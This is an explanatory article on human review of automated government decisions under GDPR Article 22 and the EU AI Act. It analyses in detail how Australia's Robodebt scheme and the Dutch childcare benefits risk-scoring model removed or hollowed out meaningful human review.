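# Human review of automated government decisions: lessons from Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and SyRI for GDPR Article 22 and the EU AI Act

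## Human review of automated decisions and the two laws that require it

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines the individual case before or after the decision takes effect. A decision is automated when a computer system makes it, or in effect settles it, by following fixed rules or applying a statistical model. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, for example, fully automates roughly 65 to 71 per cent of its parental benefit decisions, according to *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, a legal study of automation in social security.

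Governments have also used the same techniques to accuse people of owing money or committing fraud, with much worse results. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients based on a faulty calculation. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulent claims. SyRI, another Dutch system, searched government records for people likely to commit benefit fraud, until a court found the legislation behind it unlawful. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now cover the role people must play in such systems. The two articles have different requirements, which are easier to compare once it is clear what the system leaves for a human reviewer to do.

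### Three kinds of automation

Automation need not involve AI or cover the whole decision. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a committee inquiry, points out that automated decisions existed before AI. According to the chapter, a computer may make a final or interim decision, recommend a decision to an official, guide the official through the facts and the law, or do part of the fact-finding. Three arrangements matter most for human review, and a single hypothetical claim can illustrate them all.

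Suppose a woman receives €600 a month in housing support and earns €940 a month from a part-time job, which she declares correctly. In March her employer reports her pay to the tax office as €9,400. The benefits agency's computer compares the two pay figures.

If the agency has fully automated the decision, the program applies the income limit, marks her as ineligible for support in March and sends her a demand for €600. Nobody at the agency has seen her file, and if anyone ever does, it will probably be because she complained.

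If the program only makes a recommendation, it does the same calculation but shows the result to an official, and the debt exists once the official confirms it. Whether the official catches a mistake then depends heavily on what the screen shows. The slipped decimal point would be obvious next to twelve months of payslips at €940, but the official could hardly detect it from a line that reads "overpayment €600, confirm?"

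The agency might instead use a risk score, a number or category that ranks people by their estimated likelihood of fraud or error. The computer then scores her file at, say, 0.83, without deciding anything about the €600. Every file above 0.8 goes to an investigator, who asks for her bank statements and perhaps freezes her payments in the meantime. The investigator may never learn that a single figure in March raised her score. She can still clear her name, but a neighbour with a score of 0.4 would not have to.

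In practice, one of these arrangements can turn into another. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, describes how this happens in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the grade. The legal scholar Ben Wagner calls this "quasi-automation". The EDPS does not call every recommendation an automated decision, but it advises organisations to treat a system as if it ran on its own when staff rely heavily on its suggestions.

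Human review matters even more when agencies use risk scores. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that agencies may select people for checks by algorithm without a specific law, provided that they have first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and that a person then assesses the case with "meaningful human intervention". The lawfulness of the selection therefore depends partly on the quality of the later review.

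### What a reviewer is for

The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft for organisations that design review procedures, gives two examples. An algorithm may treat an amount as suspiciously high because of a misplaced comma, where a person would see a typing error. It may also draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address.

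A reviewer can also apply discretion. When developers turn a policy into code, they choose in advance which exceptions to provide for, and they will miss some that a reviewer can then allow. But the same draft concedes that reviewers bring their own biases, and that people tend to doubt a judgement they cannot quite explain when the screen shows a precise number. Anton van den Hengel, a witness before the Australian committee, went further and argued that bias is easier to find and correct in a machine than in a human.

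Then there is hearing the person. In the invented case one telephone call would settle the matter, because the woman knows what she earned and the computer does not. Only a procedure that lets her speak to someone who can act on the answer makes use of that knowledge. (Contact has its costs too: Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that people may experience a request for more information as a burden.)

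Finally, review should make an identifiable person or office answerable for the outcome. Putting an official's name on a decision is not enough. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that human overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than overseers who had one. A benefits office is a very different setting, but the same concern applies. If an agency has a clerk sign every debt notice, it can blame the clerk for a decision that the clerk may reasonably feel was not theirs.

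Human review cannot make up for a badly designed system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, its design is deficient, and the organisation should not put it into use until it has fixed the problem.

### What the reviewer needs

Regulators and researchers have tried to define when human review is real. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection regulators, set the usual legal benchmark in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary of the draft, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data,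 including anything the person concerned adds. Otherwise the review is a "token gesture". Drawing on philosophy, psychology, law and computer science, Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

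For officials who handle individual cases, these lists and the Dutch draft come down to five conditions.

- **Information.** The reviewer sees the evidence and the reasons behind the output. A bare risk score of 0.5, to take the Dutch authority's example, does not show what it rests on or how it compares with other scores.
- **Competence.** The reviewer knows the subject well enough to decide the case and understands roughly how the system reaches its results. If one person cannot manage both, a team may have to.
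- **Time.** Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declines to name a number of minutes, since that depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift.
- **Authority.** The reviewer may overrule the system, and can do so without suffering for it. The second half matters as much as the first, because staff who fear punishment for a wrong override will confirm the output.
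- **Independence.** The reviewer forms a judgement of their own and has no stake in agreeing with the machine or in saving the agency money.

Independence is the hardest of these to secure, since the reviewer usually works for the body that wants the decision made. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The researchers found that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers also need to be independent of the machine. One way to protect that independence is to have them decide some cases before they see the computer's answer, and then compare the two.

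Review is nominal when one or more of the five conditions is absent, so that it exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome. The computer's answer stands whether an official has every document but no power to alter the result, or full power but no documents. Meaningful human involvement is review by someone who could reach a different result and has what they need to do so. The conditions can be met to different degrees, however, and how much is enough depends on the decision. Sterz and colleagues observe that the same exercise of oversight may be effective in one context and not in another. Two minutes may be enough to check a date of birth but far too short to judge an allegation of fraud.

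Poland's employment service shows how several conditions can fail together. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received, and advisers had the formal power to change the category. According to the EDPS, however, the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

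### Article 22 and Article 14

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 allows such decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, and when EU or national law authorises them. In cases of contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Public agencies normally rely on an authorising law instead, for which the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person and does not specify that these must include human intervention. The EU is still negotiating changes to the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced the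 member states' position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, meaning AI systems in categories for which the Act requires special safeguards. The consolidated text of July 2026, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), these design duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, while Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to competent and trained staff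 with sufficient authority. Human oversight is broader than the review of single cases. Article 14 requires a check of each individual result only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

GDPR Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can control the system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the difference with a gate and a switch. An official who must approve each debt before it goes ahead is a gate. When the system runs by itself but a supervisor can step in, the supervisor is a switch. On its wording, Article 22 seems to be satisfied by a gate, even if the official approves three hundred debts a day without looking at them, whereas Article 14 requires a switch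 that works. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

That is probably right about the wording, though regulators have narrowed the gap by reading "meaningful" into Article 22. But it overlooks whether anyone reviews the individual case, which matters to the woman with the misreported payslip. Suppose an AI system sends out the debt notices unaided while a trained team watches the error rates and can halt the whole operation. The agency may have done much of what Article 14 requires even though no one has looked at her case. Article 22 applies to the €600 demand she receives, so the agency needs one of the three exceptions to send it. Article 22 also covers decisions made by processing personal data with any technology, while Article 14 covers only AI.

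### The main cases

That difference in reach matters because Robodebt was not AI. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* says so, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission that investigated the scheme, which described a rigid "system of business rules". EU law also does not bind Australia, so the question for Robodebt is whether rules like Articles 22 and 14 would have stopped it. The question is partly hypothetical for the European cases too, since the GDPR covers only their last years and the AI Act dates from 2024, after all of them.

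Accounts of the human role in Robodebt differ. The EDPS describes employees who were formally responsible for checking debt notices but processed many without proper review. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reported that the royal commission treated the removal of human intervention as a key factor in the harm. The table follows the commission, which heard 115 witnesses. The scheme's dates come from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

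| Case | Country | Years | Type of system | Where the human stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Australia | 2015–2020 | Fixed rules that calculated debts | Largely removed before the debt notice went out |
| Childcare benefits affair | Netherlands | 2005–2019 | Risk scores, in the later years, that selected claims for checks | Behind the score, without the reasons for it |
| SyRI | Netherlands | 2014–2020 | Risk flags drawn from linked government records | After the flag, as investigator |
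| Job-seeker profiling | Poland | 2014–2019 | Automatic sorting into three categories | At the screen, with a power to override that some managers discouraged |

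## Robodebt: removing the reviewer and making recipients disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, officials handled discrepancies in Australian welfare recipients' income figures. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) reports that the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through Centrelink, had matched its records against tax data since 1991. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023), compliance officers then reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to check for an easy explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay records before a debt could be raised.

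Robodebt kept the existing data matching but removed most of the human checking. The government expected the 2015 budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from the scheme. Those savings depended on officials doing less work. The department wanted nearly every case handled online from start to finish, with as little involvement from its own staff as possible.

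### From tax record to debt

*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people the royal commission referred to it, breaks the process into five steps.

1. The system took the pay that employers had reported to the tax office for a person over a financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June.
2. It divided that sum evenly over the year's fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each. This is income averaging.
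3. It compared the averaged figure with the income the person had declared to DHS for each fortnight.
4. Where the averaged figure was higher, DHS invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person did not manage to, DHS demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

According to the royal commission, the letter came before the averaging. The commission also says the system often averaged the pay over the period of employment the employer had reported, which might or might not be the whole year. For someone who never answered the letter, the order made no difference, but the period could determine the result.

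Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses his job and lives on a benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Suppose also, for illustration, that each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight cuts the benefit by 50 cents, and that his benefit is large enough for the whole cut to apply.

- Averaged income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
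- Supposed overpayment: (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight
- False debt: A$450 × 13 = A$5,850

A 10 per cent penalty, which DHS added to many Robodebts, would bring the demand to A$6,435. The tax figure and his declarations are both correct, and he owes nothing. Averaging has moved half of his wages into months when he had none. It has also understated his pay in the months when he was working, but he was not on benefit then, so this does not reduce the debt. If the employer had told the tax office that the job ended in December, the system could have divided his wages by 13 fortnights instead of 26 and found no debt. But employers did not have to give exact dates and could report the whole financial year instead.

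Irregular pay was common among the people the scheme targeted. Whiteford cites official statistics showing that 51 per cent of casual workers in 2018 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Australian benefit rules had for decades encouraged recipients to take part-time and irregular work. One recipient, quoted in The Conversation, had worked full-time for six months before going on a student benefit, and saw at once that Centrelink had spread the wages over the whole year.

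### What officials did in each version

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a staff guide from Services Australia, the agency that succeeded DHS, lists four versions of the programme. They differed considerably in how much work people did, but they treated unexplained discrepancies in almost the same way.

| Version | What officials did | If the recipient did not explain the difference |
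|---|---|---|
| Before Robodebt | Read the file, contacted the recipient, required pay records from employers | The officer looked for evidence before deciding whether a debt existed |
| Manual version, 2015–16 | Handled the cases by hand | Staff relied on the tax data to raise a debt |
| Online Compliance Intervention, 2016–17 | Sent callers to the website | The system averaged the income and raised the debt |
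| Employment Income Confirmation, from 2017, and Check and Update Past Income, from 2018 | Answered enquiries, with many temporary staff | Averaging continued |

Computers did the first step, data matching, both before and after 2015. Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Richard Glenn found that the online system did not produce significantly more discrepancies than the earlier manual process, according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). The big change came at the second step, in the use of income averaging. Officers had previously averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their actual earnings. Under Robodebt, averaging became the default for anyone who did not supply other figures that the department accepted.

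The manual version ran from July 2015 to July 2016, according to dates in a freedom-of-information letter on Right to Know. DHS then released the online system to about 1,000 recipients and, in September 2016, to everyone else, without properly evaluating the earlier stages. DHS had not tested the screens on users. The system sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Compliance officers also struggled with the system.

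After a public outcry, DHS paused the online system in January 2017 and improved the letters, the explanations and the website. It also had to bring in many workers on short-term contracts or through labour-hire firms, partly because the online process had failed. In Whiteford's judgement, the programme stayed essentially the same through every change of name, because recipients still had to prove that their original reports were right and DHS still averaged their income when they could not.

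### Making the recipient disprove the debt

Whiteford reads the Social Security Act as requiring the government to prove that a debt exists. In practice, Robodebt required individuals to disprove the debt. DHS wrote "You need to tell us" in letters asking people about their income, but it did not issue the letters under any legal power that would have obliged people to reply.

It is hard to disprove a debt based on wages from several years ago. The scheme reached back about five years from its launch, but DHS's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. DHS employees also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

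Many people never saw a letter. DHS wrote to the addresses it had on file, by post or through an online government account, but more than half of the reviews that led to a debt between 2016 and 2019 concerned people who no longer received any payment. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. The department therefore had good reason to expect that most people would not respond, yet it treated their silence as grounds for inferring what they had earned, even though a change of address would have explained the silence at least as well.

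People who answered truthfully could end up owing just as much. The letter asked them to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned over the period shown. Someone like the man in the example might check the A$26,000 against his tax return, see that it was right and click to confirm, without being warned that DHS would then average it. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of people subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

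The Ombudsman concluded that the project had in effect left individuals to establish complicated facts and enter the data themselves, which the department used to do (The Guardian, *Centrelink debt scandal*, 2017). Once recipients did that work, the number of officers no longer limited the number of cases. The royal commission confirms the figures commentators usually compare, about 20,000 manual reviews a year before Robodebt and 20,000 notifications a week from September 2016.

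A notification asked for an explanation and did not always end in a debt. Whiteford also reports that a Senate committee counted nearly 800,000 interventions in 2016–17, up from 20,000 the year before, and that nearly 687,000 reviews ended in a debt between 2016 and 2019. The number of debts Robodebt produced each year was roughly ten times the number of reviews officers had previously conducted each year.

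### No legal basis

Averaging was unlawful as well as inaccurate. The Social Security Act tied these benefits to what a person earned in each fortnight, so that someone with no wages got help when they needed it. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. DHS told ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal a Cabinet committee approved the following month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

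In 2017, when the scheme was already in trouble, an in-house lawyer wrote that DHS could average income "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz took the opposite view in a draft advice. The department did not act on the draft or have it finalised. By then, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals had spent over a year rejecting debts calculated from averaged income.

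Court challenges by two former students made the government address whether the debts were lawful. Centrelink had raised a debt of more than A$3,700 against the first, Masterton. It cut the debt to about A$600 within a week of her application to the Federal Court in February 2019. It later accepted the income she had originally declared, which left no debt and nothing for the court to decide. But the case had prompted government lawyers to suggest seeking advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had declared.

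The second student, Amato, learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund of about A$1,700 to repay it. DHS said she owed just over A$3,200, plus the 10 per cent penalty. After she sued, Centrelink obtained information from her employers and reduced the debt to A$1.48. The government conceded the case, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

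Because the declaration came with a settlement, the government never defended averaging at a full hearing. It later admitted in a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, that it had no proper legal basis for raising such debts (Murphy, 2021). Murphy, the judge in that case, declared a debt invalid if officials had relied solely on averaged tax data to assume that a person earned more than they reported, with no evidence that the pay was likely to have been constant and no other support for the assumption. A payroll record showing the same wage every fortnight could make the calculation legitimate, but Robodebt was designed to proceed without anyone looking for one.

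### Would a human in the loop have prevented it?

In the manual version, people processed the cases and still raised debts from tax data when recipients did not reply, so it is difficult to blame automation alone. An officer who checked the sum in the example would have found that A$450 times 13 is A$5,850 and, by following instructions conscientiously, would have confirmed an unlawful debt.

Adding staff in the later versions did not solve this either. *Accountability and justice* (2022), the Senate Community Affairs Committee's final report, described staff who could not override the automated processes. The committee took the view that a data match should only be the start of an officer's investigation. A rule that only required an official to approve each debt would have left Robodebt's method unchanged.

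Before 2015, officers gathered the evidence themselves. Masterton's and Amato's debts shrank to nothing, or nearly nothing, once Centrelink stopped relying on averages, and in Amato's case it did so by asking her employers, as an officer would have done earlier. These are only two cases, both litigated, and a department that wants to avoid a ruling has a reason to be generous. Nobody can say how many of the other debts would have remained after the same check. The Ombudsman noted in 2017 that DHS had not modelled how much it was over-recovering. The government eventually cancelled the averaged debts wholesale, though some of the recipients had probably been overpaid.

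The old method also protected people, intentionally or not, by limiting how many files officers could review. DHS planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken officers more than 43 years at 20,000 files a year. The royal commission thought the files officers had already reviewed probably accounted for most of the money. At that pace, a binding duty to obtain pay records before raising a debt would have kept Robodebt far below its actual size, even if no officer had noticed the legal problem. It would also have destroyed the business case, which is presumably why the scheme's designers did without it.

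Robodebt required recipients to find the evidence to disprove a debt, and the debt stood if they did not. Ministers nevertheless maintained in 2017 that the system had not changed at all. Averaging had existed before, so the claim may have sounded plausible, but the royal commission called it a falsehood.

### What became of the staff's warnings

A former Centrelink employee told the royal commission that colleagues had regarded averaging as "an illegal and unfair practice" from the first day, according to extracts from staff submissions published by Riotact (2023). Many of the staff who made these submissions withheld their names because they feared repercussions. The Canberra Times reported that several public servants, including a frontline worker, Ms Taylor, told the commission that their concerns had not been taken seriously.

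The department's culture helps to explain why so little came of this. SBS News reported that a public service taskforce found that senior leaders were intimidating, employees felt unable to raise risks, and managers often saw criticism as holding up government policy. Outside reviewers had trouble too. In January 2017 the Digital Transformation Agency, the government's own technology adviser, got four days for a review of the online programme that should have taken four weeks. It insisted that nobody present its involvement as an endorsement, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Ombudsman cleared the scheme's rules that April, but the anti-corruption commission found in 2026 that an official had first misled him.

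Accountability for ignoring the warnings came years later. The New Daily (2024) reported that the public service commissioner had found 12 breaches by Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS, including responding insufficiently to whistleblower complaints and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme. He also found that she had caused averaging to resume. The anti-corruption commission later found that she had not acted corruptly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes and that managers have a process for reviewing and answering their feedback. These measures would help with a warning like Ms Taylor's, but would not by themselves give an officer the power to stop a debt.

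An officer who thinks a single case is wrong can look for another payslip, but a case file has no place to record the objection that the whole method is unlawful. Robodebt's staff needed a way to send that objection to someone who could suspend the programme. The people with that power had already received legal advice suggesting the method was unlawful.

### Counting the people and the money

Published totals for Robodebt differ, mostly because they count different things. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) repeats the figures Murphy used in 2021, which are the clearest starting point.

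| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 433,000 people; at least A$1.763 billion | People against whom the government unlawfully asserted averaged debts, and the total of those debts | Murphy; Beach |
| About 381,000 people; about A$751 million | Those from whom it recovered money, and how much | Murphy; Beach |
| A$746 million to some 381,000 people | Refunds after the government's decision in 2020 | Royal commission |
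| A$1.751 billion | Debts written off after the same decision | Royal commission |
| A$721 million to 373,000 people | Refunds as announced with the November 2020 settlement | Whiteford |
| More than 500,000 people | "Victims" of the scheme, in a government statement of 2023 | Prime Minister of Australia |

The A$1.751 billion almost certainly includes the debts people had already repaid, because it is so close to the full value of the unlawful debts. Adding the refunds to it would count those debts twice.

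The overall cost is harder to establish. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two class action settlements, of A$112 million and A$548.5 million, add up to A$2.42 billion, so the figure probably includes all three. But the refunds returned money the government had no right to take, and the cancelled debts were never validly owed. Excluding both leaves A$660.5 million in settlements, plus the cost of running, investigating and unwinding the scheme. By either count, the scheme lost money, although it was supposed to save more than a billion dollars.

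*Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021) reports that the first settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, paid nothing to almost a third of the group members. Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a massive "stuff-up". After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants returned to court alleging misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

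The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) invited people to register for a share of the new A$548.5 million deal. Beach set the 2021 orders aside and approved the deal on 23 June 2026. The deal provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. It also covers people who developed a recognised psychiatric illness because a group member had died. Beach noted many documented deaths connected with a Robodebt.

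AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people will share the compensation, with payments due before the end of 2026. Caulfield's (2026) *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* reported that the company that financed the lawsuit receives A$35 million of the compensation first and has gone to the appeals court over its payout. The remainder averages about A$3,500 per person, less than either Masterton or Amato was originally told to repay, including the penalty.

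Parliament still had to legislate to stop Centrelink from treating the compensation as earnings and cutting recipients' benefits again. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the bill, which excludes the compensation from the social security income test, became law on 18 September 2026.

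## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: reviewers who saw a score but no reasons

From 2013 to 2019, Toeslagen, the benefits division of the Dutch tax authority, used a computer model to select childcare benefit claims for review, and an official then examined and decided each one. This process involved far more human review than Robodebt did, but a missing signature could still cost a family tens of thousands of euros.

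### Payment first, checks later

Childcare benefit reimburses part of what working or studying parents pay a registered childcare provider. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an investigation of the model, low-income households could get back up to 96 per cent of the cost and high-income households 33.3 per cent. Toeslagen paid the benefit in advance and calculated the final amount afterwards, and parents had to repay any excess.

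Toeslagen had eight weeks to pay, so the money usually went out before anyone had checked the claim, and any demand for repayment came much later. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens investigation report of July 2020, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes this as a political choice that relied heavily on trust and left the system open to abuse. Toeslagen had focused increasingly on fraud since 2011, and did so even more after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

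The director of Toeslagen told the investigators that the risk classification model, which the agency introduced in April 2013, was meant to catch mistakes while parents were still receiving advances, so that they would not face a large bill at the end of the year.

### How the model picked applications

Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen explained the method in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Data analysts and enforcement staff proposed indicators based on past experience, and the model calculated which combination best separated correct from incorrect applications. There were a few dozen indicators, including the distance between the home and the childcare centre.

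The model used combinations of facts, such as the number of residents at an address and the number of children. It linked these two because two residents might be a single parent with a child, or two adults with no child there, and the second situation is unusual for someone claiming childcare benefit.

Each month, before the payments went out, the model scored applications between 0 and 1, and those with the highest scores went to officials. An employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that officials received the top 100, but Toeslagen said they checked in principle everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. The totals fit Toeslagen's account better, since the model selected about 26,000 childcare applications in 80 months, or about 325 a month. Van Huffelen said the number also depended on how many staff were available. A parent's chance of a check therefore depended partly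 on other people's scores and on the agency's staffing.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, and it appears on surviving scorecards, which list the points for each indicator, from March 2016 until October 2018. On the May 2018 scorecard, Dutch applicants and those whose nationality was missing or unknown got 8 points, and other applicants got −1. Fewer points evidently meant a higher risk. Foreign nationality alone could not produce a high risk score, and the model did not use second nationalities. Staff dropped the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors.

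A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that Toeslagen could have used less intrusive data and that the practice was discriminatory. A second indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Van Huffelen's successor, Aukje de Vries, acknowledged in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that this too could be linked to nationality. Her ministry analysed about 79,000 people whom officials had reviewed after the model selected them, and found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented.

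Staff had not recorded their reasons for choosing indicators, so nobody could establish why nationality was included in the model. De Vries admitted this in a written parliamentary exchange, Azarkan and De Vries (2022), *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, Toeslagen's managers adopted a data protection impact assessment for the model only in March 2021. They had already shut the model down permanently in July 2020.

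### What the official received

The tax authority told the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in writing that the responsible employee "does not know why the system selects a case". The regulator also found that employees could not see which indicators had produced a score. Amnesty International reached the same conclusion in 2021, but it drew on the regulator's report, so it provides little independent confirmation.

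Most officials may not have seen a score either, since Azarkan and De Vries record that the cases arrived with only a citizen service number attached. However, a screening team that assessed fraud tips added the model's scores to its assessments, and could pass that information on to fraud teams and to the officials who did manual reviews. Some of those officials may therefore have had a score without the reasons for it.

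De Vries presented the lack of information as a protection, because an official who receives only a service number cannot treat people differently based on other characteristics. This is partly right, since reviewers cannot defer to a score they have never seen. But the official then had to open the file, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that employees looked at nationality there during manual checks. The official presumably also knew that any case in this pile was considered suspicious.

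Knowing why a claim scored high could have saved the official and the parent work. If the distance to the childcare centre had raised the score, for example, a single question to the parent might have settled the matter. Without the reasons, the official could only check the claim against the legal requirements in general and look for anything wrong.

### From selection to debt

This invented example of what could follow is based on practices that officials have documented. Suppose a single mother's childcare costs €12,500 a year. She receives 96 per cent of that, €12,000, in monthly advances and must pay the remaining €500 herself. In December she reports a change in her hours, and the model ranks her report among the month's riskiest applications.

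Toeslagen held back the change during a manual review. Amnesty says that selection for review immediately suspended payments. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the agency's own study of these reviews, that was true of new applications, but parents who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount until the official had finished.

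The official now decides how much proof to request, from a few documents to complete evidence for a longer period. Here the official asks for the contract, the invoices and the bank statements for the whole year, and finds that the mother paid the centre €450 of her €500. Until October 2019 Toeslagen applied the law so strictly that a small shortfall like this, or a missing signature on the contract, could invalidate the entire claim. The official stops the benefit and demands all of it back.

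| | Low-income mother | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare bill | €12,500 | €12,500 |
| Benefit received | €12,000 | €4,163 |
| Left unpaid to the centre | €50 | €50 |
| Repayment if the benefit followed the costs actually paid | €48 | €17 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing practice | €12,000 | €4,163 |

The same €50 costs the poorer parent almost three times as much, simply because she was entitled to more help.

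She might also struggle to find out what she had done wrong. Amnesty reports that parents who asked which document was missing or incorrect often got no answer. But the agency's study found that 441 of 448 request letters in its sample of childcare cases clearly stated what the parent should send. Both accounts can be true, since a letter may list ten documents and the later decision may still not explain which one was inadequate. Amnesty also relied partly on a National Ombudsman report about 232 families in a group fraud investigation, where the lack of answers may have been worse than in ordinary checks.

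Parents who sent nothing, or not enough, in reply to a request letter should have received a reminder before Toeslagen stopped their benefit. The study covered 100 childcare cases in which the model had selected the application and the official then stopped the payments. In 88 cases the parent had not replied fully, and only 6 of those parents got a reminder. Officials telephoned the parent or a third party, such as the childcare centre, in 15 of the 100. In some work processes Toeslagen sent the reminder and stopped the money at the same time, although the law required it to wait until the deadline in the reminder had passed.

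Toeslagen's debt collection could do further damage. It first offered a standard payment plan. A parent who could not afford it could ask for a personal plan based on her means, unless the authority attributed the debt to "intent or gross negligence". Amnesty, citing the parliamentary inquiry of 2020, reports that staff applied this label by default to people they regarded as fraudsters once the debt passed €3,000, without checking whether it was deserved. Both families in the table would be over that limit, though neither would have come near it with a proportionate correction. Parents with the label could end up below the subsistence minimum, and the tax authority sometimes refused to join a voluntary settlement of their debts. Of the 26,054 childcare applications that the model selected, 3,085 (nearly 12 per cent) led to the label.

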